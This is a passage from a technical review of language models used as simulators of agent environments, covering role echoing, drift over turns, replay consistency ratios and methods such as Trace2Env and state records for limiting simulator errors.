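| Client | With GPT-4o-mini as responder | With DeepSeek-V3.2 | With Qwen-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 63% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12% | 41% | 24% |
| Qwen-Plus | 9% | 33% | 19% |

The average echoing rate is 47% when a model talks to itself and 33% when it talks to another model. The choice of client makes a bigger difference than whether the model talks to itself, so this gap may not mean that self-simulation causes echoing. GPT-4o-mini has high rates as a client with every responder, and Qwen-Plus has a higher rate with DeepSeek than with itself.

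Luo and Laban then replaced the standard role labels in each model's conversation history with labels that marked every earlier line as the model's own or its partner's, and changed nothing else. Annotators read all of the new conversations and found no echoing in any pairing, although an automatic judge still flagged between 3% and 24% of the conversations.

The new labels did not fully stabilise the client's personality. To measure stability, Luo and Laban asked the client about its values, way of coping and motivation before and during the conversation, and compared the meaning of the answers. The answers changed less with the new labels in most comparisons, but DeepSeek's answers about motivation did not become reliably more stable.

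Luo and Laban suggest three causes of echoing and changing personalities, all of which they present as hypotheses:

- **Ambiguous labels.** Chat models learn from transcripts with a "user" and an "assistant". In a conversation between two models, these labels can make a partner's line look like the model's own.
- **Training as an assistant.** Developers train these models to give help, and rarely to ask for it, so a model playing a client may slip back into giving advice.
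- **Feedback.** One slip enters the other model's history, which makes a similar slip more likely there, and so on.

The experiment fits the first hypothesis best, because only the labels changed. It does not rule out the others, since clearer labels could also weaken the habit of giving advice and dampen the feedback.

The risk for self-simulated training data depends on the task. Verma and colleagues used GPT-2 for the dialogue games, and it has no chat labels or assistant training, so only feedback could explain echoing there. In Twenty Questions, an answerer limited to "Yes." and "No." can hardly take over the guesser's role. The risk is higher in Car Dealer, because a buyer who starts to talk like a seller might agree to a bad price. In WebShop, actions and pages look so different that a role swap would be easy to spot. Clear labels are easy to add in any of these tasks, but they only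 identify who wrote each line and don't help with errors such as a false search result.

### Does drift level off?

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) dispute the idea that models inevitably get worse over a conversation. They used GPT-4.1 as a stand-in for a model that keeps to its goal. At each turn, they gave GPT-4.1 and a test model the same history and calculated the KL divergence between the two models' predictions for the next reply.

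In one task, the models repeatedly rewrote a passage as three formal bullet points over eight turns, while new instructions pushed them towards a chattier style. In the other, the models played airline and retail customers in τ-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. In both tasks, the divergence fluctuated around a fairly steady level. In τ-bench, reminding the model of the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12%.

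This result is compatible with growing drift, because Dongre and colleagues measured the divergence at each turn, which corresponds to a single term in the sum. Even if every term stays the same, the total grows in proportion to the number of turns. Their finding is evidence against a rising error rate, at least in short conversations, but it does not show that whole trajectories stop diverging.

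Dongre and colleagues go further and argue that some force pulls the divergence back towards an equilibrium. They fitted a straight line relating the divergence at each turn to its change by the next turn. The slope was negative for every model, meaning that high values tended to be followed by falls. But noise around a fixed average would also produce a slope of about −1, because an unusually high value is usually followed by a more ordinary one. Without reminders, the slopes were −0.96, −1.05 and −1.43. The divergence may therefore have been steady because each turn depended little on the one before.

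The estimates with reminders are also unreliable. Dongre and colleagues describe a consistent downward shift in the equilibrium, but their estimate for Llama-3.1-70B rises from 14.8 to 15.7. For Llama-3.1-8B the slope is −2.44, which would imply swings that grow at every turn. Eight turns are probably too few to estimate this kind of process.

The experiments also leave out much of what could make errors spread in a simulated environment. In τ-bench, the agent's replies were fixed and the tools were real, so an odd remark from a customer could not create a false booking that later turns relied on. The model playing the customer also had its goal in the prompt throughout, which gave it a correct reference that a model playing WebShop lacks. The dialogue results are therefore more relevant to a simulated customer or car buyer than to a simulated shop or database.

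### Harmless and temporary errors

Many differences between a simulator and the real environment do not matter, but KL divergence counts every difference in wording, including the TextWorld door that "looks well-built" instead of being "a wooden door". The derivation correctly describes how far apart the two sets of texts are, but the spoiled-trajectory figures are based on the further assumption that every error ruins the trajectory. Counting only errors that change which actions work would lower the error rate per turn, though the remaining risk would still accumulate in the same way.

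In reinforcement learning, errors that change the outcome of an episode usually distort the learning signal. Mao and colleagues examined groups of eight attempts at the same task, which GRPO scores relative to one another. Of 434 groups in which the simulator had misjudged at least one attempt, correcting the mistakes changed the learning signal in 422. In the other 12, every attempt had the same wrong result, so the scores were equal before and after the correction. This count excludes mistaken pages that did not affect the final verdict. There may have been many such pages, since the simulator judged between 86% and 96% of episodes correctly, depending on the stage of training.

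Other errors stop mattering after a while. The spoiled-trajectory figures assume this never happens, and Talvitie's squared bound assumes the worst possible loss after any wrong state. Talvitie also gives a bound that allows for recovery by counting a turn only if the simulated state is still wrong then.

Suppose a sound trajectory has a 2% chance of going wrong each turn, and a wrong one has a 20% chance of recovering. The share of wrong trajectories approaches $0.02/(0.02+0.20)$, or 9%, and is already 8% at turn 10. Without recovery, it would be 45% by turn 30. With recovery, the share levels off, so the lost reward would grow in proportion to the length of the episode instead of its square.

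How often the agent recovers from an error depends on the environment. In the real WebShop, a new search returns the correct results whatever the agent did before. BOOST allows only one search, so the agent can't recover this way, and a second search would return another invented page anyway. In ALFWorld, if the simulator wrongly lets the agent pick up a mug, every later turn in which the agent carries, cools or puts down the mug depends on that mistake.

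Internal coherence can make recovery even harder, although Verma and colleagues count it as an advantage of using one model for both roles. If a simulator invents a shirt on the second turn and stays consistent, the shirt will still be in stock at the same price on the seventh. To return to the real catalogue, the simulator would have to contradict what it wrote earlier.

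## Measuring drift against the real environment

The calculations of spoiled trajectories used assumed error rates. To measure drift, researchers have to compare a simulator with the environment it imitates. The least demanding method is to compare single predictions with a recording. A more demanding one is to track the environment's state through a simulated episode and check every reply against it. The most demanding is replay, running the agent's whole list of actions in the real environment.

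The experiments below all treat the simulator as separate from the agent. They show which errors each test can detect and how serious those errors can be, but do not give an error rate for a model that plays both roles.

### One-step fidelity

To measure one-step fidelity, a researcher cuts off a recorded trajectory after one of the agent's actions and has the simulator predict the next observation. The recording already contains the environment's actual response, so the environment does not need to be running.

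For *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded GPT-4o acting in four environments, in episodes of up to 50 turns, and kept both failed and successful episodes. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to simulate the environments, using 70,000 trajectories for WebShop and 40,000 for each of the other three. They also prompted larger models to simulate the environments, with either no examples or three. A prediction counts as correct only if its text matches the recording exactly and it correctly indicates whether the task is complete.

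| Simulator | ALFWorld | SciWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples | 44% | 46% | 8% | 58% |
| GPT-4o, three examples | 57% | 49% | 14% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 65% | 57% | 18% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77% | 73% | 49% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 99.87% | 98.60% | 70.60% | 79.05% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 99.71% | 98.64% | 70.45% | 77.24% |

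A model that writes self-simulated data usually works from a prompt, so the prompted rows are the closer comparison. Even these may be too favourable, because Verma and colleagues simulated WebShop with Llama-3-8B, a weaker model than GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.5. The simulators also had help in ALFWorld and SciWorld, where their prompts listed the complete starting state, including the contents of closed cabinets.

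Exact matching is a harsh standard, however. Giving Claude three examples raises its accuracy in TextWorld from 18% to 49%, probably because they show the wording of the game's replies. Li and colleagues therefore treat their TextWorld figures as a lower bound. On a fifth benchmark, StableToolBench, the simulator has to reproduce the output of a single tool call. No prompted model reproduced any output exactly, while the fine-tuned models did so about 49% of the time.

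The test's main weakness is that it uses only real histories, so mistakes cannot build on each other. If the simulator makes a mistake at turn three, it still receives the correct observation before predicting turn four. Chen and Chen's planning experiments, the closest test of one model as both agent and environment, have the same weakness because the model made each prediction from a true history.

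### Correct replies and wrong states

A simulator can also return the right observation after an action but fail to reflect the action's effects in later observations. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, give the example of an agent that deletes a file called report.txt. The computer may print nothing, so the simulator's immediate reply is easy to get right. The mistake appears only if the agent later tries to open the file and the simulator shows its contents.

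Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, tested how often this happens. They describe three ways in which simulators fail:

- **Hallucination:** the simulator invents a plausible change that the action would not have caused.
- **Logical inconsistency:** the fields within one reply contradict each other.
- **State drift:** the simulator loses an earlier change because it has no lasting memory of it.

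The benchmark has 400 tool calls from 167 small software systems, such as one that manages mutual funds. For each call, the model receives all the stored data, the call and the tool's source code. It has to write the tool's reply and list every change to the data. Liu and colleagues got the correct answers by running the code.

The test covered seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with extended reasoning switched off. The models got the resulting data right at least 99% of the time when a call changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something. Accuracy was between 36% and 72% for a single change and at most 4% for five. It was somewhat higher for certain calls with seven or more changes than with five, mostly because these calls repeated one simple update many times.

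Models often wrote the right reply even when they got the data wrong. Liu and colleagues found that, when a call had three or more changes and the model got the data wrong, four of the seven models still wrote exactly the right reply 50% to 64% of the time. An agent would see no sign of a problem until a later action depended on the missing change, and a test that compares only observations would mark the turn as correct.

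The models probably follow the code better than these figures suggest. Some of the changed values, such as timestamps, depend on when the code runs, so no model could work them out from the prompt. The benchmark is also a poor test of state drift, the third kind of failure, because every call starts from the correct data.

### State checks by turn number

To find out when errors occur, a researcher has to let the simulator continue from its own output. A separate program can track the state, such as where the agent is and what it is carrying, and check whether each of the simulator's replies matches it. Somebody has to write the program's rules for each environment, but the researcher can then measure how accuracy changes over an episode.

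*Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (Deshpande, 2026) reports checks of this kind from training small agents in ALFWorld, SciWorld and AppWorld. In AppWorld, agents use simulated apps for payments, music and email. The paper compares two simulators, Qwen3.5-27B and SDAR-8B, both further trained on 239,403 trajectories from other environments. Qwen3.5-27B writes its replies from left to right, like most language models. SDAR-8B is a masked diffusion model, which starts with a blanked-out stretch of text and fills in the words over several passes, not necessarily in order.

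| Simulator | Replies that pass, turns 1–5 | Replies that pass, after turn 25 |
|---|---|---|
| SDAR-8B | 96.8% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.1% | 89.4% |

The failure rate more than doubles for both simulators, from 3.2% to 8.3% and from 3.9% to 10.6%. This is evidence that simulators get worse in later turns, unlike the models in the short dialogues that Dongre and colleagues studied. Deshpande describes the drift as bounded, which may be true of the rate per turn. But even if the rate stayed at 3.2% and failures were independent, 62% of 30-turn episodes would contain at least one failed check.

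Part of the increase may come from which episodes last beyond turn 25. An agent still working by then may have a harder task, or may be stuck and trying unusual commands. The mix of environments may also differ. Comparing early and late turns within the same long episodes would remove most of this problem.

Other features of the set-up make drift look smaller. In ALFWorld, a program updates the simulator's prompt at every turn with the agent's location, its inventory and the known contents of each cupboard. A model that plays both roles from a transcript has to infer all of this, so it would probably fail more often.

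The logged episodes include clear cases of a simulator losing track of the environment's state. In SciWorld, one simulator let the agent pick up the same thermometer at turns 6, 15 and 17. Human reviewers also noticed that SDAR-8B tended to get stuck after an error. In one case, an earlier error led it to return a timeout every time the agent retried a navigation command, although the command would have worked the first time in the real environment.

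State checks catch only the errors their rules cover. A program that tracks objects and rooms will not detect a made-up price. A language model acting as judge may be even less sensitive. In an earlier study of 50 AppWorld episodes with more than 25 turns, such a judge rated the coherence of the diffusion simulator at 4.6 out of 5 and the left-to-right one at 4.7. Both scores are high, and the left-to-right simulator scored slightly higher even though the state checks ranked the diffusion simulator first.

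### Replay and the consistency ratio

Replay tests whether the actions in a simulated episode would have worked in reality:

1. The agent attempts a task in the simulator, and the researcher saves its actions.
2. The researcher resets the real environment to the same starting point and enters the same actions in the same order.
3. The real environment scores the result.
4. The agent also attempts the task in the real environment, choosing its own actions as usual.

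The consistency ratio compares the two success rates over a set of tasks:

$$\text{consistency ratio} = \frac{\text{success rate of replayed actions}}{\text{success rate when acting in the real environment}}$$

Li and colleagues ran this test with seven agents: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The success rates below are averages over the agents, with the fine-tuned Qwen model as the simulator. The last column gives the ratios for the Llama simulator.

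| Environment | Real success | Simulated success | Replay success | Ratio, Qwen | Ratio, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| SciWorld | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| TextWorld | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| WebShop | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 0.67 | 0.76 |

In the three text games, most of what the agents did in the simulator also worked in the real game. WebShop was harder, mainly because the simulator could not reproduce the search results. When Li and colleagues supplied real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

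The WebShop average of 0.67 also gives more weight to strong agents, because Li and colleagues divided the average replay rate by the average real rate. The simple mean of the seven agents' ratios is 0.59.

Replay gives one result per episode, so it does not show when the simulated trajectory departed from the real environment. Comparing the real and simulated observations at each step would show this. Replay also fixes the actions in advance, so the agent cannot respond to a real error message as it normally would.

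The replay test also requires a task that exists in the real environment. The simulated shopping trips of Verma and colleagues qualify because each begins with a recorded WebShop instruction and search. In a replay of the failed shirt order, the agent's second action, the click on an unlisted product, would fail. Replay would not work for an airline customer invented by a model, because the real booking system has no record of that person.

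### Why the ratio can exceed 1

With the Qwen simulator, the ratio for GPT-4.1 in ALFWorld is 1.04. The ratio can exceed 1 because the agent attempts each task twice, once in the simulator and once in the real environment, and may take different actions each time. Sometimes the actions it chose in the simulator happen to work better.

Chance affects the ratio most when an agent rarely succeeds. With the Llama simulator, GPT-4o-mini has a ratio of 1.27 in ALFWorld, from success rates of 9.74% and 7.69%. Those rates correspond to 19 and 15 successes in 195 episodes, a difference of four.

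A simulator might also make it easier for the agent to find a solution that works in the real environment. In SciWorld, the simulator's prompt lists the task's subgoals, which the agent does not see. If the simulator's replies hinted at these subgoals, the agent could find a working solution that it would have missed in the real game. Li and colleagues do not report testing for this.

*Beyond State Consistency* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the ratio can also look good when the two sets of successes barely overlap. It proposes a pairwise ratio, the share of tasks solved in the real environment that the replayed actions also solve. This ratio can't exceed 1.

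In one WebShop experiment, Qwen3-8B solved 29 of 200 tasks in the real shop, and its replayed actions solved 24. The ordinary ratio is therefore 0.83, but the pairwise ratio is 0.345 because only ten tasks were in both sets. The other 14 successful replays were for tasks the agent had failed in the real shop. The overlap is still larger than chance, since a random 12% of tasks would include about three or four of the 29.

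The agents in this experiment used deterministic settings, so the differences came from the text of the pages. Some of these differences may not have come from serious errors, because a harmless change in wording can also lead an agent to click on a different product.

### Weak agents in a simulator

GPT-4o-mini, the weakest agent in *From Word to World*, has a ratio of 1.00 in ALFWorld but 0.70 in SciWorld and 0.71 in TextWorld. According to the Qwen simulator, the agent completed every TextWorld game, but only 69% of its action lists worked in the real games. Its WebShop ratio of 0.16 is very uncertain because the replay success rate was 0.97%, or about one success in a hundred episodes.

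Li and colleagues suggest that weak agents take actions unlike those in the GPT-4o recordings, so the simulator has not learned how the environment responds to such actions. Huang and colleagues found a more extreme case with a Qwen simulator trained by the same method. The tiny agent Qwen3-0.6B solved none of 200 TextWorld games, but the simulator reported success in 85.

Agent strength only partly explains the ratio. Li and colleagues write that strong agents such as GPT-5 reliably exceed 90%, but GPT-5's ratio is 0.89 in SciWorld and 0.61 in WebShop. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved every TextWorld game, both real and simulated, but only 76% of its simulated solutions worked when replayed in the real environment.

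Li and colleagues also trained a SciWorld simulator on recordings from four agents instead of GPT-4o alone, with 4,000 trajectories in each case. For agents outside the training data, the average ratio rose from 0.83 to 0.91, but the average replay success rate hardly changed, from 33.3% to 33.7%. Most of the apparent improvement in the average ratio came from GPT-4o-mini, which rose from 0.49 to 0.81 while its replay success rate rose from about 6% to 10%. Gemini's ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.82.

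These results matter for self-simulated data because developers often generate it for an agent that is not yet good at the task. Such an agent will try many wrong commands, and a simulator trained mostly on competent play may accept them.

### Does every error ruin an episode?

We can use the one-step and replay results to test whether any wrong observation spoils the rest of a trajectory. If it did, and if errors were independent and the agent otherwise did equally well in both environments, the consistency ratio would be roughly the one-step accuracy raised to the number of turns. The turn counts in this table are illustrative, and the accuracies and measured ratios are for the Qwen simulator.

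| Environment | One-step accuracy | Illustrative turns | Predicted ratio | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.87% | 30 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 98.60% | 30 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 70.60% | 10 | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 79.05% | 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 |

The prediction is close to the measured value for ALFWorld and much too low elsewhere, and different turn counts would not change this. The 40 successful ALFWorld runs that Long and colleagues recorded averaged about 21 turns, which gives a prediction of 0.97. Huang and colleagues report around ten turns per episode in their experiments, which would lower the WebShop prediction to 0.10, further from the measured 0.67.

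The most likely reason is that many of the errors are harmless, like the reworded door in TextWorld. In WebShop, a results page fails the exact-match test if just one of its ten products is wrong, but the agent may click on one of the other nine. Training on 70,000 shopping trips has also exposed the simulator to many of the shop's real products, so some of the products it lists may be real and fit the request.

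Errors in WebShop are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose each five-turn trip has one search, and the simulator gets every results page wrong but everything else right. Its one-step accuracy would be 80%, close to the measured 79%, yet every trip would contain an error. If all errors were fatal, the ratio would be zero. A ratio of 0.67 would mean most of the wrong results pages still led the agent to a successful purchase.

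The close match in ALFWorld may be partly a coincidence. The formula can't produce a number above 1, but the individual agents' ratios range from 0.87 to 1.04. ALFWorld is also a poor test of the assumption because it has so few wrong observations that nearly all episodes should succeed on replay, whether or not the errors are fatal.

### A simulator that reports 97% success

The ratios in *From Word to World* come from simulators trained extensively on the environment. Long and colleagues tested a simulator that had only a prompt, using 100 ALFWorld tasks and 40 SciWorld tasks. They compared it with their own system, Trace2Env, which gives the simulator rules and examples from recorded trajectories and keeps a running record of the state.

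| Environment and simulator | Real success | Simulated success | Replay success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, prompted | 93% | 97% | 3% | 0.03 |
| ALFWorld, Trace2Env | 93% | 88% | 85% | 0.91 |
| SciWorld, prompted | 85% | 92.5% | 45% | 0.53 |
| SciWorld, Trace2Env | 85% | 87.5% | 60% | 0.71 |

In ALFWorld, 97 episodes ended in success under the prompted simulator, but at least 94 of those successes were false. A developer who kept only the successful episodes as training data would keep almost all of the false ones. The simulated success rate was higher than the agent's real one, so the agent would have seemed slightly better than it was, even though almost none of its solutions from the simulated episodes worked.

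One example suggests how the rate could be so low. The agent tries to put down a box of tissues with a "put" command, which this version of ALFWorld does not accept. In the real game, nothing happens and the agent is still holding the box. The prompted simulator reports that the box is in its new place, and the rest of the episode stays consistent with that mistake. Trace2Env rejects the command, and the agent then asks for help, finds the "move" command and completes the task.

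Most ALFWorld tasks end with putting an object somewhere, so a simulator that always accepts the wrong command could spoil nearly all of them. The 3% would then reflect one repeated mistake more than a general inability to simulate a household, and listing the valid commands in the prompt might prevent many of the failures. The example doesn't show how many failures had this cause. Deshpande's ALFWorld prompt treats "put" and "move" as interchangeable, so the versions of the game may differ, or that prompt may contain the same mistake.

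The drop is smaller in SciWorld, where almost half of the prompted simulator's episodes worked on replay. But there are only 40 tasks, so the difference between 45% and 60% is six episodes.

### Does the agent act the same?

Since many wrong observations are harmless, Huang and colleagues argue that text similarity is the wrong standard for a simulator. They would judge it by whether the agent makes the same choice after the simulated page as after the real one. Ideally, the agent would give every possible action the same probability in both cases:

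$$\pi(\cdot \mid h, \hat o) = \pi(\cdot \mid h, o)$$

Here $h$ is the history up to and including the latest action, $o$ is the real observation and $\hat o$ is the simulated one. Many commercial models do not reveal these probabilities, so Huang and colleagues use a simpler measure. They take the next action $a$ from a real recording and calculate how likely a fixed reference agent, Qwen3-8B, is to take it after each version of the page:

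$$R = -\left|\,\bar\ell(a \mid h, \hat o) - \bar\ell(a \mid h, o)\,\right|$$

The term $\bar\ell$ is the action's average log-probability per token. The best possible score is zero, when the action is equally likely after the simulated page and the real one. The score is lower if the simulated page makes the right action either less or more likely than the real page does.

To compare this measure with others, they altered real observations in two ways. The first change removed details that did not matter for the next action, and the second removed the object the agent needed, such as the product it was about to click. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and a good measure should score the first change as less serious.

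| Measure | Irrelevant details removed | Needed object removed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's behaviour | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Word overlap (F1) | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.47 | 0.82 |

Word overlap and the GPT-4o judge both prefer the observation that makes the next action impossible, because most of its text is unchanged.

Huang and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned simulators further, using the behaviour measure as the reward. In WebShop, the Qwen simulator's one-step accuracy barely changed, from 79.05% to 79.19%. The pairwise ratio rose from 0.345 to 0.483 for the agent Qwen3-8B and from 0.76 to 0.84 for GPT-4o, with smaller gains for Qwen3-32B and GPT-5. Across all 16 combinations of agent, simulator and environment, the ratio rose in 13 and stayed the same in three. In TextWorld, the Qwen3-0.6B agent's false successes fell from 85 to 19.

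The gains for single agents are uncertain because the increase for Qwen3-8B represents four more tasks out of 29, and Huang and colleagues trained each simulator only once. The gains also depend on the reference agent. With Ministral-3-8B in that role, the ratio for Qwen3-8B stayed at 0.345, but the ratio for Qwen3-32B rose to 0.576, more than with the original reference agent.

The behaviour measure also shares the main weakness of one-step fidelity, because it compares pages that follow a true history. It also depends on what information the reference agent uses. If that agent always clicked on the first result, a page with invented prices would get a perfect score. A more careful agent trained on that page could still learn to choose the wrong product because of the false prices.

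## Limiting drift while the data is being generated

A developer generating simulated trajectories can try to limit drift by adjusting the amount of real text copied, the number of turns simulated, the simulator's memory, the use of ordinary code for some answers, and the simulator's training data. Most of the evidence comes from simulators that are separate from the agent, so it shows what each remedy can do but not how well it works when one model plays both roles.

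### Starting from real search results

In *From Word to World*, Li and colleagues raised GPT-4o's consistency ratio in WebShop from 0.56 to nearly 1 by starting the simulated episodes from real search results. The published success rates fit 32 successes in 109 episodes in the real shop, but only 18 on replay when the simulator wrote the search results. Starting from real results must therefore have recovered nearly all of the 14 missing successes.

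This shows that most of the harmful error came from the results page. The simulator still wrote the product pages, confirmed the options and judged the purchases, but its mistakes in those steps rarely spoiled an episode. After a click on a real product, the simulator has to describe only that product, which may well have appeared in its 70,000 training trips.

An ordinary prompted model has no such training. A real results page would give Llama-3-8B the names, codes and prices of ten products, but the model would still have to invent their sizes and colours. Self-simulated data may therefore need a real product page as well. The reported gain is for GPT-4o only, and a weaker agent might make more use of the simulator's other mistakes.

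BOOST's real prefix ends one observation too early to get this benefit. The recorded trip already includes the real results for the search that the prefix copies, so copying that page too would take no extra effort. A developer could also send every query to the real search engine and let the model write the other pages. Searching a live shop is safe to repeat, unlike buying from it, but this approach requires access to the shop while generating the data.

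*DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which trains web agents by reinforcement learning in a simulator, also starts each imagined episode with the first page of a real website. If that page is a home page with a search box, the simulator still has to invent the search results. *DynaWeb* also mixes recorded expert trajectories into the training data at random. These contain no simulated text, so they reduce the share of training data that can drift, but they do not make the imagined episodes more accurate.

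### Simulating fewer turns

A simulated continuation can also start in the middle of a recorded episode. Janner and colleagues did this for robot control in 2019 and called the method branched rollouts. Their simulator starts from many different states in the recorded data and runs for only a few steps from each, so its errors can build up only over those few steps rather than over a whole episode.

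Suppose a simulator has a 2% chance of a fatal error at every turn. In 30-turn episodes, about 26% of all simulated turns come at or after such an error. In three-turn branches, about 4% do. A developer could generate ten branches in place of each long episode and get the same number of turns with far fewer spoiled ones.

The main difficulty is that a short branch may end before the task does. WebShop gives a score only after a purchase, so three turns that start from a results page may produce no score. The developer then can't keep only the successful trajectories and needs another way to judge the actions, such as a model that predicts the eventual reward. A branch that starts from a product page avoids this, because the agent can pick a size and colour and buy within three turns. It also begins after the two pages that depend most on the catalogue. However, an agent trained only on such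 branches would get no practice at searching.

Branches also start from situations in the recordings. If GPT-4 made the recordings, these are situations that GPT-4 tends to reach, and a weaker agent may run into quite different problems.

The developer can let the length of a branch vary by having the simulator write each observation several times and ending the branch when the versions disagree. In WebShop, the simulator's repeated attempts at a results page would probably list different products, while its responses to a click on a size option would mostly agree. The branch would then stop at the search, where the developer could fetch the real results page.

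Comparing versions catches an error only if the simulator doesn't make it consistently. In Chen and Chen's experiments, Llama-3.1-8B treated most failed commands as successful. If a model makes that mistake every time, the versions agree and the branch continues. A second model might produce a different result and reveal the error, but then one model no longer does all the simulation.

Ding and colleagues simulate whole episodes with a simulator that learns to describe only what an action changes on a web page, and then applies that description to the current page. Two successive pages are usually almost the same, so a model trained to write out the whole next page mostly learns to reproduce unchanged text. To create the training examples, they had another model, gpt-oss-120b, describe the changes between recorded pages.

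Their simulator, however, predicts the next page from only the current page, the action and the instructions, without the earlier history. If an agent puts a jacket in its basket and then opens a page that does not show the basket, the simulator's input no longer includes the fact that the jacket is there. When the agent opens the basket later, the simulator has to guess what is in it.

### Keeping a record of the state

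Giving the simulator the full history does not completely solve this problem, because it still has to work out the current state from many old messages. Trace2Env, by Long and colleagues, keeps three kinds of information separate:

- **The worldbook** describes how the environment behaves in general. A language model writes it once from recorded trajectories, and it stays fixed after that. It contains the available actions, the kinds of facts that can change, rules inferred from the recordings, and the original observations that support them.
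- **The episode state** lists what is currently true, such as which files exist.
- **The episode memory** stores the actions and observations so far.

When the agent in the earlier example deletes report.txt, the simulator looks up the delete command in the worldbook and finds that it normally prints nothing. The simulator then proposes an empty reply and a change to the list of files. At the validation gate, a program applies the change to a copy of the state and checks that it concerns a fact the worldbook allows to vary, has the right type and breaks no known rule. If the change passes, the program saves it. When the agent tries to open the file ten turns later, the state shows that the file is gone, and the worldbook supplies the wording of the error message.

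The simulator must also avoid copying facts from other episodes. A recorded episode may show how a computer displays a file, but the file's contents apply only to that episode. Trace2Env therefore labels each example it retrieves as supporting evidence, as uncertain, or as a guide to format only.

The validation gate does not stop every error. When it rejects a change in the standard set-up, the program discards the change but still sends the agent the proposed reply. The agent could therefore read that a booking has gone through when the state contains no booking. The gate also accepts any change that fits the format and breaks no known rule, even if the real environment would not have made it. In the tissue-box episode, Trace2Env rejected the wrong "put" command because the worldbook covered invalid commands, whereas the format check alone might have accepted it.

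Long and colleagues measured what each part contributes by having GPT-5.2 score 354 single predictions of a computer terminal's output, on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5.6 Sol was the simulator.

| System | Score | Model calls per reply | Cost per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 55.8 | 1.0 | about $0.04 |
| Worldbook pasted into the prompt | 59.1 | 1.0 | $0.05 |
| Trace2Env with a fixed lookup | 63.1 | 2.4 | $0.05 |
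| Trace2Env without the episode state | 63.9 | 3.3 | $0.14 |
| Full Trace2Env | 64.9 | 5.0 | $0.19 |

The full version of Trace2Env lets the simulator decide repeatedly what to look up before it answers. A version with a single fixed lookup keeps about 80% of the full version's gain over the plain prompt at 29% of the cost. A 30-turn episode would cost about $5.60 with the full version and $1.20 with the plain prompt.

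Removing the episode state lowers the score by only about one point, with a standard error of 0.8. But every prediction in this test follows a real history, whereas a saved state should help most when the simulator is continuing from its own earlier mistakes. The replay results are more relevant, and they show Trace2Env doing far better than the plain prompt in ALFWorld. But that comparison changes everything at once, and a worldbook that simply lists the valid commands might account for much of the gain.

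Trace2Env needs few recordings. The ALFWorld worldbook came from 40 successful episodes, while Li and colleagues used 40,000 trajectories to train simulators with slightly higher consistency ratios. The comparison is rough because the agents and tasks differ, but it suggests that a strong model with good notes can replace a lot of training data. However, the resulting simulator is slower and more expensive.

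### Reusing earlier answers

In *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a simpler form of memory. They train Qwen3 agents with 8 and 14 billion parameters on 15,096 invented tasks, each with its own invented tools. A separate model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, simulates the tools. For each task, the system keeps a list of past tool calls and their answers. If a new call has the same meaning as an earlier one, the simulator repeats the old answer. Otherwise, it writes a new answer and adds it to the list.

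The list is short enough to fit in the simulator's prompt. With 16 attempts at a task and about ten calls per attempt, it can have at most 160 entries. By the end of training, it had 30 on average.

The purpose is to treat all attempts at a task equally, because GRPO compares them. Suppose two attempts look up the same customer, and the simulator returns "gold member" in one and "regular member" in the other. One attempt may then succeed and the other fail even though the agent did the same thing in both, and training would reward or punish the agent for the simulator's inconsistency.

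The list makes answers consistent, but not correct. If the first answer is wrong, every later attempt receives the same wrong answer.

The list can also return wrong answers when a tool changes something, because it stores each answer under the tool's name and the details of the call, regardless of what has happened between calls. If an agent checks an order, cancels it and checks it again, the two checks are identical calls, so the rule would return the old answer. If one attempt checks the order only after cancelling it, the agent in another attempt might be told that the order is cancelled, even though it has cancelled nothing. A simulator that detects the cancellation could depart from the rule, but a stored state would handle these cases more reliably.

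Lyu and colleagues write that the list makes training much more stable, but their main experiments do not include a version without it. With 5,000 training tasks, an 8-billion-parameter agent did no better when they used the much larger Qwen3-235B as the simulator. They conclude that simulating a tool is simple and doesn't need a strong model.

This conclusion may not extend to real tools. Lyu and colleagues used invented tools, so there was no correct output for a larger model to produce more often. Liu and colleagues found that even strong models usually got the data wrong after a tool call that changed something.

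### Letting code answer

In a database, the cancelled order stays cancelled because the cancellation changes a row that every later lookup reads. The language model can write the database and the program around it in advance, and then isn't needed during the episode.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, built 1,000 environments in this way with a system called Agent World Model. For each one, GPT-5 performs these steps:

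1. It invents a service, such as an online shop, and ten tasks that a user might want done.
2. It designs a database that can support those tasks and fills it with sample records.
3. It specifies the tools that the agent can call and writes the code that runs them.
4. It writes a check for each task that compares the database before and after the agent's work.

The system runs the generated code and returns any error message to GPT-5, which has up to five attempts to fix the code. An average environment has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code. The whole process costs about $57 per 100 environments.

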